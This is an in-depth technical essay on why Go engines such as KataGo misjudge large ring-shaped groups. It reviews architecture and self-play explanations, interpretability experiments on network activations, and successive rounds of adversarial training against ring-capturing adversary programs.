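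The experiment also doesn't rule out double counting. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but it still has to work out which of them belong to the same group. It could do this by combining partial totals from overlapping stretches of a chain, and on a ring it might count the overlaps twice. Testing this would require examining the network's activations, because win rates don't show how it counts.

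Before training the transformer, the team had tried giving convolutional networks larger patches, but this didn't reduce the problem. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, pointed out that they had trained these networks on old KataGo games, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the players in those games misjudged rings, even a better-designed network would have had little chance to learn to judge them correctly.

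Stronger evidence that architecture matters comes from a network that combines the two designs. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), compared two ten-block networks. (This Wu is not KataGo's creator.) One was purely convolutional. The other, which they call ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks placed among them. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, and the researchers tested them on 24 games in which the ring adversary had played KataGo:

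| | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in judging the rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the ring adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |

For the first row, each network predicted who would own the points under the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4. Answering 0 every time would give 1, and guessing +1 or −1 at random would give 2 on average. The convolutional network did worse than random guessing, so it was systematically wrong about the rings rather than unsure. If ResTNet's answers were mostly confident, an error of 1.07 means it was wrong about 27% of the time, close to the share of games it lost.

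ResTNet is also the stronger player, but not by enough to explain the difference. Against a set of older KataGo networks, it won 60.9% of its games, while the convolutional network won 53.6%, a gap of about 50 rating points. ResTNet was also much better at recognising ladders, whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. This suggests that the transformer blocks help with long-distance patterns in general.

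The 720 games behind each figure in the second row came from only 24 starting positions, each played 30 times, so the percentages are less certain than 720 independent games would make them. Every game also started with a ring already on the board, so the loss rates are hard to compare with those from complete games. More importantly, Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against ResTNet. FAR AI's transformer looked fairly safe until researchers there retrained the adversary against it.

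KataGo's own transformers would be a better test than either experiment, since they are much stronger and have had far more training. In September 2026 KataGo's developers reported that even these networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix. The announcements about the networks don't mention rings. Even if the networks judged rings well, it would be hard to credit the architecture, because the project has been adding ring positions to its training games since December 2022.

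### Does self-play explain it?

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* identifies self-play as a likely remaining cause. An engine that trains against itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and habits. Neither side has a reason to explore strategies that the other handles well, or appears to handle well. Both can settle on a way of judging groups that works in their own games but fails badly against a player who plays differently.

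Self-play could cause a network to misjudge rings in two ways. If neither player aims for rings, few will appear in the training games. When one does appear, the result may mislead the network, because an opponent with the same blind spot may fail to capture a ring even when it could. If capturing the ring would decide the game, and the opponent captures only one such ring in ten, the most accurate forecast for self-play is a 90% chance of winning for the ring's owner.

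The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues is evidence that the misjudgment doesn't require self-play. It learned from human games instead. Strong human players would usually capture a ring once it was doomed, so the results it learned from should mostly have been right. It still judged the rings less accurately than random guessing would have. The network is small, with ten blocks, and 24 games is a small sample, but wrong results from self-play can't explain its errors.

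Rings are rare in both human games and self-play. If Wu's estimate also holds for amateurs, the million Tygem games contained fewer than 1,000 large rings whose safety was in doubt. This supports the scarce-data part of his explanation, which doesn't depend on the type of network. FAR AI's researchers mention a similar possibility, that the weakness comes from deep learning in general rather than from self-play.

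The running sum explains why a network misjudges rings and why its estimate is usually too optimistic. Rarity alone doesn't explain the error, because a network that had hardly ever encountered a ring could still judge one correctly if it had learned the right concept from ordinary groups, as human beginners seem to do after a few examples. Self-play helps explain why the mistake lasted through millions of games, since the opponent made the same mistake and so wasn't led to exploit it.

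## What has been found inside the network?

KataGo rates a doomed ring as safe, but its outputs don't show where in the network the mistake arises or whether an earlier layer evaluates the ring correctly. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tried to locate the mistake by comparing the network's activations, layer by layer, on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. They also compared the network with versions of itself from before and after it had trained on rings. They found two channels that respond strongly when a ring closes, but didn't establish what those channels do.

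### Four pairs of positions

A network that judged groups correctly would respond in nearly the same way to both positions of a minimal pair, because everything that decides the game is the same in both. Wang and colleagues used three such pairs, plus a control pair in which the ring was broken throughout:

| Pair | What changes | State of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Two neighbouring stones change colour | Dead in both positions |
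| From a human's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead in both positions |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Alive in both positions, and KataGo is winning |
| Control, from the same game | The most recent stone moves | Already broken in both positions |

In the constructed pair, the change doesn't affect the score, the best moves, or any group's status or liberties. In the pair from the human's game, the score changes by at most one point, which doesn't affect who is winning. But many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two positions in each pair very differently.

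In the real game behind the pair with the living ring, KataGo's last move had closed the ring. The researchers had KataGo play a nearby connecting move instead, so that the stone they wanted to shift wasn't the latest one. KataGo's input includes the last five moves, so shifting the latest stone would have changed the recorded history as well as the board. The control pair does change both, which makes it a fairly demanding check on whether the network reacts to any small edit.

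### Comparing nine checkpoints

The researchers then took nine checkpoints from KataGo's training, roughly 250 million training steps apart. The middle one was the network that the adversary had learned to beat. The last two had trained partly on games that began with rings on the board. All nine evaluated the positions without search.

The oldest and newest of these checkpoints are each about 1.02 billion steps away from the attacked network. If the networks had merely drifted apart during training, both should differ from it by similar amounts. A much larger difference in the newest one suggests that the ring positions mattered.

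The attacked network has 40 blocks, and the researchers recorded the activations of its input layer, each block and the final output of the blocks. Activations tend to get larger in later layers, so they also measured differences relative to the size of the activations. Let $a_{\ell,c,p}$ be the attacked network's activation at layer $\ell$, channel $c$ and board point $p$, and let $b_{\ell,c,p}$ be the same activation in another checkpoint. The normalized difference is

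$$D_\ell=\frac{\max_{c,p}\,|b_{\ell,c,p}-a_{\ell,c,p}|}{\max_{c,p}\,|a_{\ell,c,p}|}$$

The checkpoints hardly differ by this measure up to about layer 11, after which the newest one begins to separate from the others. The gap becomes pronounced from about layer 16 and is especially clear from layers 21 and 22. The researchers infer that training on rings may leave the early layers almost unchanged, and that the misjudgment happens later, perhaps around layer 21.

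A maximum can be misleading because it depends on a single number. Each layer has 256 channels with 361 points, or 92,416 activations, and one unusual activation among them is enough to produce a large $D_\ell$. As a check, the researchers averaged the differences within each channel before taking the maximum:

$$\bar D_\ell=\frac{\max_c\left|\frac{1}{361}\sum_p (b_{\ell,c,p}-a_{\ell,c,p})\right|}{\max_c\left|\frac{1}{361}\sum_p a_{\ell,c,p}\right|}$$

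All the checkpoints look similar by this measure up to layer 21, after which the two trained on rings differ from the rest. The result therefore doesn't depend on one stray activation.

But the second measure, averaging, has its own bias towards signals spread over the whole board, even though a judgment about one group might well appear only at that group's stones. If a channel changes by 1 at each of the 40 stones of a ring and nowhere else, its average change is 40/361, or about 0.11, compared with 1 for a channel that changes by 1 at every point on the board.

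The curves also come from just one position, the closed ring in the human's game. The researchers don't give curves for an ordinary position, so the newer checkpoints might have changed in these layers for many positions besides rings.

The early layers show little, which is unsurprising because each block can carry information only two points in any direction. Information therefore needs about ten blocks to get halfway round a ring of 40 stones. If the network double-counts liberties or eyes, the error can't begin before then. Finding little in the early layers is consistent with double-counting, but also with any other method that has to take in most of a large group before judging it.

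### Two channels that change across the whole board

To see more than one number per layer, the researchers plotted all 256 channels of individual layers as small boards. At layer 26, two or three channels differed between the attacked network and the newest checkpoint at every point on the board, most clearly the ones they call M4 and K15. Layer 25 showed nothing comparable. A few early layers also differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

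The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the network fixed and broke the ring. Training on rings changed these channels in much the same way, so in this respect the retrained network responds to a closed ring roughly as the old network responds to a broken one.

The results for M4 and K15 in the attacked network were as follows:

| Pair | Difference between the two positions |
|---|---|
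| From a human's game | Strong, over the whole board |
| Constructed by hand | Strong, over the whole board, with the opposite sign |
| Living ring | Clearly visible but fainter |
| Control | Nothing unusual |

The researchers found that the sign of these activations depends on whose turn it is, which explains the opposite sign in the constructed pair.

The same channels are unlikely to have appeared repeatedly by coincidence. If two of the 256 channels stood out at random in each pair, the chance of getting the same two again would be 1 in 32,640. The two channels also show no unusual change in the control pair, which is evidence against the possibility that they react strongly to almost any edit.

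This is good evidence that the network contains a signal that changes when a ring closes, even though nothing important on the board has changed and the group is just as dead as before. It fits a misperception better than a wrong goal, because a network that perceived the ring correctly but had a different goal would be less likely to respond this way.

The evidence also fits one kind of wrong goal. If KataGo had learned to value rings for their own sake, closing one could also change these channels and raise the evaluation. The living ring doesn't settle which explanation is right. The researchers suggest that its signal is fainter because the group is alive, so the ring creates less of an illusion. But the open ring in that pair could still be completed, and KataGo may treat such near-rings as closed. The network's responses to the two positions might therefore differ less than in the other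 pairs, whether or not the ring is alive.

### A view of the ring, or only of the result?

The signal at M4 and K15 may reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which would make it a consequence of the mistake. In Wu's design for KataGo, some blocks use whole-board averages and maxima to add the same number to a channel at every point. This would produce the pattern by changing the channel across the whole board at once. Ordinary convolution spreads information too slowly to do this. If layer 25 really has no similar signal, the change at layer 26 probably came through such averages.

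The value head also uses averages over the board, so it can easily use a channel that shifts at every point. Such a signal can indicate to the value head that the position is good, but it can't show the policy head which group needs a defensive move. For that, the network would need a signal tied to the ring's own stones, such as a lower estimate of their safety. That estimate might be in an earlier layer, where a search for the largest differences could miss it.

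Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the checkpoints begin to differ in earlier layers. They say the problem appears to affect the two channels most, and suggest investigating further or intervening there.

A different control pair could separate the two possibilities without training anything. In the existing control, neither the ring nor, presumably, the forecast changes, so a channel that carried the forecast would not change either. The researchers could instead compare two positions without rings, with an ordinary large group dead in only one of them, so that the expected winner changes. If M4 and K15 changed just as strongly, they would be carrying the forecast, whereas no change would suggest they have more to do with rings.

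The analysis has two larger gaps. Nobody altered M4 or K15 to see whether KataGo would play differently, so there's no evidence that the channels cause the blunder. The researchers also looked for large differences between two sets of activations, but didn't train a probe, which is a model that would read eyes, liberties or group status from the activations. No published study appears to have applied such a probe to positions with rings.

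### Reading a ring's status from the ownership head

KataGo's ownership head comes close to showing whether a group is alive or dead. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to map territory on a scale from +1 for Black to −1 for White.

Wu has used the ownership head this way on rings. In his forum thread about Pelrine's wins, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know that the network had a concept of life and death, let alone which wrong generalization it had made. Wu, posting as lightvector, replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" But he had edited many positions by adding a liberty, filling an eye, or making or breaking a connection, and had watched how the predicted owner of each group changed. As in his crosscut comparisons, the large mistake appeared only when a connection closed the ring, and not when he changed the status of neighbouring groups in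 ways that shouldn't have affected the fight.

These readings count against the idea that KataGo simply values rings. Such a preference could raise the estimated chance of winning, but it wouldn't explain why the network predicts that the ring's stones will still be on the board at the end of the game. But Wu gave no figures. The closest thing to a measurement is the squared error that Ju and colleagues reported for their own networks, which learned from human games.

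An ownership map can also show directly whether KataGo overrates its opponent's rings as much as its own. Wu, who posts as hexahedron in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, expects it does. If he is right, swapping the colours should reverse the signs of the predictions, but the error should remain.

An older experiment of Wu's suggests how the network arrives at such predictions. He trained several small networks with too few layers to carry information across the board, and looked at their ownership predictions along large groups with one or two eyes. The networks predicted that stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions were uncertain for stones farther along the same connected group. A network that used a single label for the whole group would have given every stone the same prediction. These networks seem to have passed information about the eyes from stone to stone until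 they ran out of layers. This supports the part of Wu's account about how information travels, but it doesn't show that the network counts anything twice on a ring.

The ownership head is also a limited probe. Like the value head, it learned from self-play, so it may be predicting that the opponent will fail to capture a doomed ring. It reads only the end of the network, not the earlier layers.

For engines without an ownership head, ownership can be estimated by having the engine finish a position many times. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* checks KataGo's ownership maps against Leela Zero this way, with Leela Zero finishing a position 200 times at 20 visits a move, and averages the final owner of each point. For a ring that survived half the time, the average would have a standard error of about 0.07 on the scale from −1 to +1. Having KataGo finish ring positions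 in the same way would show how often doomed rings survive in its own self-play, and the results could be compared with its ownership head.

### What probes can read in Go networks

Researchers have trained probes on Go networks for other purposes. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) searched two networks for concepts that human players use. They collected 9,524 full-sized games with 458,182 comments from volunteer reviewers. One network had learned to imitate human moves and played at a decent amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, which, like KataGo, misjudges rings.

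Tomlin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer of both networks. Some predicted whether a pattern such as an eye, a cut, a wall or a ladder was on the board, according to hand-written rules. Others predicted whether the human comment on the position used a given word, such as "eye" or "atari". The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

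| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns found by rules (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Atari" in the comment | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" in the comment | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The networks' scores for "eye" and "atari" are low, but the imitation network does receive information about atari. Its input sorts stones by their number of liberties, so a group in atari is marked before the first layer. The "atari" score is low because the scores depend partly on what reviewers choose to mention, and they often don't mention an atari that both players can see. The low score for "eye" could still mean that the networks barely represent eyes.

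The patterns found by rules are a better guide. Probes detect them almost perfectly, mostly from early layers, which suggests that ELF OpenGo can recognize simple local shapes. Its trouble with rings would then have to come from how it combines those shapes into a judgment about a large group. Tomlin and colleagues didn't test this. Their labels record whether an eye exists somewhere on the board, not which group it belongs to or whether that group will live.

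Even a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites a program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Lovering and colleagues found that the program's network encodes which points no longer matter, yet the program still plays on them. Similarly, a probe might find that KataGo encodes a ring's true status even though its moves depend on something else.

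Wu's early work suggests that networks contain information about status that a probe could detect. He trained a small network only to predict human moves, not the winner or the score, yet one of its channels came to resemble a map of predicted territory. Networks apparently form such estimates because the estimates help them choose moves, even when they aren't trained to output them.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

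Researchers studying ladders in Leela Zero went further and changed the network's activations. If the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the path of the chase, the fleeing stones can connect to it and escape, so continuing the ladder is usually bad for the attacker. Leela Zero is convenient for studying ladders because, unlike KataGo, it receives no ready-made information about them.

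The researchers built 50 pairs of positions, each with and without a breaker. Without one, Leela Zero's policy head typically gave the ladder move a probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave 3.4%. They then copied selected activations from the position with the breaker into the network while it was processing the position without it, a technique called activation patching. They measured the effect as

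$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}{\log p_{\text{with}}-\log p_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and an effect of 1 means they accounted for the whole change.

Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. In a typical position, copying channel 118 cuts the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%, even though the input board has no ladder breaker. This edit changes only 1,805 numbers in a network with 40 blocks and 256 channels.

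Channel 118 detects breakers whether or not there is a ladder to break. When the researchers moved a stone to remove the ladder, the network chose quite different moves, but the channel barely changed. They couldn't fully explain how the channel gets its information. In the first four layers, 154 channels accounted for only about 40% of its effect. The result covers ladders running in one direction, though the other directions seem to have similar channels.

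This goes beyond the analysis of M4 and K15 because the researchers changed a channel and saw the move probabilities change. It also shows that a channel's appearance can mislead, since one that seems to recognise ladders turned out to respond to something simpler. The researchers also found that Leela Zero uses the top edge of the board to store its assessment of passing, and checkerboard patterns to store its assessment of who is winning, so an activation at a given point needn't describe that point.

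The ladder researchers didn't look at the ring attack. A group of trainees in the same programme worked on a problem related to liberty counting but made little progress. Rings may be harder than ladders, since a ladder's outcome can depend on one distant stone, while a ring's depends on a large, irregular group and everything around it.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would be to read the network's estimate of a ring's status, change that estimate, and see whether KataGo then defends. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts a similar experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal Othello moves from game transcripts. Researchers used probes to recover the board from the network's activations. When they changed this internal board but left the transcript alone, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, which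 shows that it used the internal board to make its predictions.

For KataGo, researchers could start by training probes on ordinary positions without large rings. At each layer, one probe would use a stone's activations to predict whether its group is alive, dead or unsettled, and another would predict whether the group has no eyes, one eye, or two or more. Eyes are probably a better target than liberties, for the reasons Wu gives and because KataGo's input already includes low liberty counts. The input also marks some unconditionally safe areas, so the researchers should train the same probes on the raw input. If those probes predict a group's status just as well, finding that status in the activations isn't evidence that the network worked it out.

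A strong player or an exact solver would have to confirm the probe's labels, at least for the ring positions in the test. If the labels came from KataGo's own forecasts, the probe would learn to reproduce those forecasts, even where they are wrong.

The researchers would then apply the probes to minimal pairs. A probe might fail on a ring only because it was never trained on one. The broken ring controls for this because it is as large and unusual as the closed one. If the probe classifies the broken ring as dead and the closed one as alive, when both are dead, the probe can handle such shapes and the network's estimate changes when the ring is closed. If it classifies both as dead in some middle layer, the network represents the correct status there but loses it or doesn't use it later.

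The pairs that Wang and colleagues used wouldn't be enough for the last step. Their rings are either beyond saving or already safe, so a correct estimate wouldn't make KataGo defend them. The experiment needs rings that one move can still save. The positions from the search tests are a good source, because an expert has already marked the saving moves. Wu has also published a set of test positions, and its living rings could be used to check that a probe doesn't classify every ring as dead. Rotating and reflecting a position gives up to eight versions of it, which makes it easy to test whether a result depends on orientation.

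Even breaking such a ring without changing whether it can be saved would be informative. If KataGo defends the broken ring but abandons the closed one, it's hard to argue that it lacks the goal of saving large groups in danger.

The researchers would then correct the estimate inside the network. At each stone $p$ of the closed ring, they could replace the activations $a_p$ with

$$a'_p=a_p+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{unsettled}}-\mu_{\text{alive}})$$

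where $\mu_{\text{unsettled}}$ and $\mu_{\text{alive}}$ are the average activations at stones of ordinary groups with that status, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The target should be "unsettled" and not "dead", since a sensible player doesn't spend moves on a group that can't be saved. The later layers would then process the corrected activations as usual.

Activation patching is a second way to do this and doesn't need a probe. The researchers could copy the activations at the ring's stones from the broken version into the closed one, one layer at a time, and apply the ladder study's formula to the probability of the saving move. The first layer where copying restores the defence would be a good place to look for the fault.

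The main outcomes would point in different directions:

| Probe's reading of a closed ring that needs a defensive move | After correcting the reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | KataGo defends the ring | Misjudgment |
| Alive | KataGo still plays elsewhere | A wrong goal, or an estimate that doesn't guide its moves |
| Unsettled in middle layers, alive in later ones | KataGo defends if later layers keep the earlier reading | The network loses or overrides a correct judgment |
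| Unsettled throughout | There's nothing to correct | A wrong goal, or an override close to the outputs |

The second row is ambiguous, as the Hex example shows. To interpret it, the researchers would first have to show that the same edit makes KataGo defend ordinary groups that it rates as safe. If the edit works on those groups and fails only on rings, that would strengthen the case for a cause other than misjudgment. They would also need to test random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might make the network play differently.

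An edit to the ring's stones should also have an effect specific to that ring. If KataGo gave a higher probability to the moves that save the ring, with little change in moves near other groups, that would be evidence that the edit had corrected its perception. An edit that merely lowered the estimated chance of winning might instead make KataGo take risks all over the board.

The change could matter in a game without being large. By the rough calculation used earlier for KataGo's search, if the saving move's policy probability rose from 0.1% to 10%, the search would first try it after about four visits instead of about 33,000.

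The same tools could test for an override like the one Sandmann and colleagues found in chess. Leela Zero's policy head gives recognizable results when applied to middle layers, though these results come close to the final output only after about layer 30. If the saving move ranked high in a middle layer and then dropped, the network would have identified the defence and then overridden it. Leela Zero suits this test because its input contains no liberty counts, which could confuse the result.

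FAR AI's transformer would be a good second network to probe. It is vulnerable to the ring attack but does not use convolution, so a probe could show whether it makes the same mistake about eyes and status or blunders for a different reason.

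## Why has adversarial training only partly fixed the weakness?

KataGo has trained on ring positions since December 2022, and the adversary that exposed the weakness now rarely beats it. Newer adversaries do, mostly by capturing rings. The extra training taught KataGo to judge the kinds of ring it had practised on, but it still misjudges slightly different kinds.

### Starting games from ring positions

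Wu used a mild form of adversarial training, which is further training on positions or games in which an opponent exploits the engine. He picked positions from the ring adversary's games and had KataGo begin about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. KataGo played both sides, and the network learned from these games in the usual way. Players online kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added those, the share of games starting from such positions rose to a few tenths of a percent.

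Wang and colleagues quote a message in which Wu says he spent hours adding "contrastive examples" by hand. These show the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. The contrasts push the network towards learning which rings die. If every ring in the new positions had been doomed, it could simply have learned that all rings die.

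Self-play can correct the network in such positions even though both players start with the same blind spot. When a game begins a few moves before the capture, the search sometimes finds it, and the ring's owner loses. The value head then learns to rate that position lower for the ring's owner. A search that starts a few moves earlier can now use the better estimate, so the correction can spread backwards from the capture.

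KataGo trained on few examples. Judging by the amount of training data, it played about five million games between the change and May 2023. Only 0.08% of those, or about 4,000 games, would have started from rings.

That was still enough to stop the original adversary. It had won all 50 test games against the last network before the change, which used 200 visits a move. Against the May 2023 network, it won 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo didn't search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. The adversary's win rate fell over months, and KataGo networks of several designs improved at about the same rate for a given amount of data.

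Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half its original training, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven games out of 40. It still won by capturing rings, although in the game that the researchers show, the ring was in the middle of one side rather than in a corner. The retraining also lowered its win rate against its old target, the June 2022 network, from 97.3% to 55.8%.

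The repair increased the compute needed for the attack. The researchers roughly extrapolated that the adversary would have needed about 10,000 GPU-days of retraining to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It had passed that win rate against the unrepaired network with about 2,200 GPU-days in total. The researchers thought far more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

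### New attacks on the repaired networks

KataGo's training continued, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports attacks on two later networks. By December 2023, the project had collected 3.3 times as much data since the change as it had by May 2023, and by May 2024 it had 4.7 times as much. The researchers trained three new adversaries:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Games won by the adversary |
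|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "continuous" (rings) | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "continuous" (rings) | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "gift" (no rings) | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | "big" (rings) | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | "big" (rings) | 65,536 | 56% |

The continuous adversary is called that because the researchers kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network during training. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary's shapes varied. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had made many of the other shapes ineffective.

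In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo learned these defences faster than it had learned to resist the original ring attack.

The big adversary, named after its large, oblong rings, then beat the May 2024 network after 293 GPU-days of extra training, whereas the continuous adversary had needed 1,098 from the same starting point. The researchers stopped training the big adversary while it was still improving, because games against a deeply searching opponent take a lot of compute to generate. Including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, it used 9% as much compute as KataGo's training.

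The big adversary also beats older networks it never trained against. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. So the weakness to large, oblong rings existed before Wu added the new positions in February 2024, and adding them didn't remove it.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. In many similar positions this does no harm, because KataGo can take one stone back. Here, taking it back would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary arranges the stones so that one of its own dead groups comes back to life when KataGo cannot recapture.

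KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids, so the network has the information it needs. But Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions barely changed when he switched to a different version of the rule. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, and the same shape is usually harmless in real games. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from the harmless cases, which is much like his account of rings.

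### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In Wu's games, the player attacking the ring is KataGo itself, which may not know how to capture it. FAR AI's researchers tried a more thorough method, in which the victim played complete games against an adversary that did know. They began with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Retrain the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
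2. Retrain the adversary against the new victim.

After some preliminary tests, the researchers set the share of training games against the adversary at 18%. With a much larger share, the victim often became worse at ordinary Go, and with a much smaller one it learned to beat the adversary more slowly.

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because those games were still in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent played ordinary Go badly. The training also made it somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost about two-thirds of its games against the network it had started from, although it was still clearly superhuman.

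The adversary from the ninth round beat the final victim in 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits per move, and in 42% when it used 65,536. The adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. Its entire training took 26% as much compute as the victim's, if the victim's total includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries.

The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly once their victims used 16 visits or more. The researchers think these adversaries had got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little. They doubt that the victims were harder to exploit, because the ninth adversary beat all nine victims even when they searched deeply. If the weaker adversaries did get stuck, the victims that trained against them next may not have learned much.

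All nine adversaries captured rings, but the stones inside the rings kept changing:

- In the first round, the adversary built a small living group and led the victim to form a ring with an eye.
- In the second, the inner group was very large.
- In rounds four to six, it was small again. The adversary staked out territory of its own and let the victim invade, which cut off a few of the adversary's stones and formed a ring around them.
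- In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained up to three ko fights.
- In the ninth, it was a small diamond with a square ring around it.

A human who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The player only has to capture the inner group before losing the ring, which is easy because it has few liberties. The victim engines, however, behaved as if they had to learn each version separately.

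Since the final victim might have learned to resist only the descendants of one adversary, the researchers also trained two others against it. The "atari" adversary started from the early checkpoint that attacked large groups but did not yet focus on rings, and it still ended up using the ring attack. Trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of its games against the victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

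Its attack uses a shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap, with two empty points between them. If the opponent takes one of these points, the owner takes the other and stays connected, so the joint is normally strong. The adversary leads the victim into building a ring held together by these joints, and leaves many of its own stones in atari nearby. It surrounds the ring and finally threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari.

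The "stall" adversary, which began from the finished ring adversary, passes on its first few moves. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it plays Black, it relies on a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once.

The gift, atari and stall adversaries searched 600 positions a move in these tests, slightly more than their victims, but they didn't need the extra search to win. When the researchers cut them to 64 positions a move and left the victims at 512, the adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

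The nine rounds of adversarial training did help. Neither the atari nor the stall adversary could do much against a victim that searched deeply, whereas the original ring adversary beats the original KataGo even at ten million visits. But when an adversary stops improving in training, that isn't good evidence that no stronger attack exists. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

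### Beating the repaired engines by hand

Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the unrepaired KataGo by hand, also studied the new adversaries' games and tried their attacks without a computer's help. Against the December 2023 network, he got these results:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Gift | Won when KataGo did not search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | Won at 512 visits, after more than 20 attempts |
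| Big | Won at 4,096 visits, on the third attempt |

The gift attack is easy to set up but hard to time. It works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't read the two or three further moves that would reveal the mistake. If there are valuable points elsewhere, KataGo takes those instead, and if there aren't, it keeps reading in the area and finds the danger. Pelrine couldn't balance the whole board precisely enough, though the trained adversary could. Ring attacks require less precision, since anything that draws KataGo's search away from the ring helps.

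When Pelrine tried the continuous attack, he copied the adversary's shapes carefully but still failed many times. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He thinks this may have made KataGo less likely to examine what the move did to the ring. Even with 4,096 visits, KataGo got the critical position from that game wrong. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats, so it may exploit something subtler that he didn't identify.

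The big attack was much easier. The inner group had to be large, but not so large that KataGo could invade it or link the ring to other stones. Pelrine also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo couldn't save the ring by capturing one of them.

These results strongly suggest that a human can also exploit the repaired KataGo. But they come from one expert, who had more practice with ring attacks than almost anyone and had the adversaries' games to study. He beat KataGo far more easily before the repair.

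### Why doesn't the repair carry over to new rings?

Wu's explanation starts with how many kinds of ring fight there are. A ring can be large or small, and its connections solid or loose. It may have no eye, a small eye, or an eye of four or more points, which behaves differently in a fight. The eye may be one of the false-looking but real eyes of a two-headed dragon. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. The number of liberties each group has also varies, and there may be kos or another ring inside the first.

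These features multiply quickly. Suppose there are three sizes of ring, three kinds of eye, two answers to the dragon question, two kinds of connection, three states for the inner group and three kinds of fight. Suppose also that the ring, the inner group and one outside group each have between one and eight liberties. The number of combinations is

$$3\times3\times2\times2\times3\times3\times8^3=165{,}888$$

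Some of these combinations can't occur, but the calculation also leaves out kos, the exact shapes and the rest of the board. The roughly 4,000 ring games KataGo had played by May 2023 could have covered only a small part of this range.

But variety can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much and KataGo handles them well. Wu argues that self-play explores ordinary fights thoroughly, but that too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings. A player who counts each liberty once doesn't need separate training for each kind of ring, so the variety matters only because the network seems to learn from cases without finding the general rule.

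Tests against unfamiliar opponents suggest that adversarial training teaches something more general than individual positions, since practice against one family of rings gave some protection against another. The continuous adversary, which trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the final victim of the nine rounds, which had never played it. The victims steadily improved against this adversary over the first four rounds and then stopped improving.

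Protection was much weaker in the other direction. The ninth-round adversary had never trained against the December 2023 network, but beat it in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Training on Wu's ring positions and the nine rounds of adversarial training left some of the same gaps. As with Leela Zero, an adversary's low win rate against a victim it hasn't trained against is only weak evidence that the victim judges rings well.

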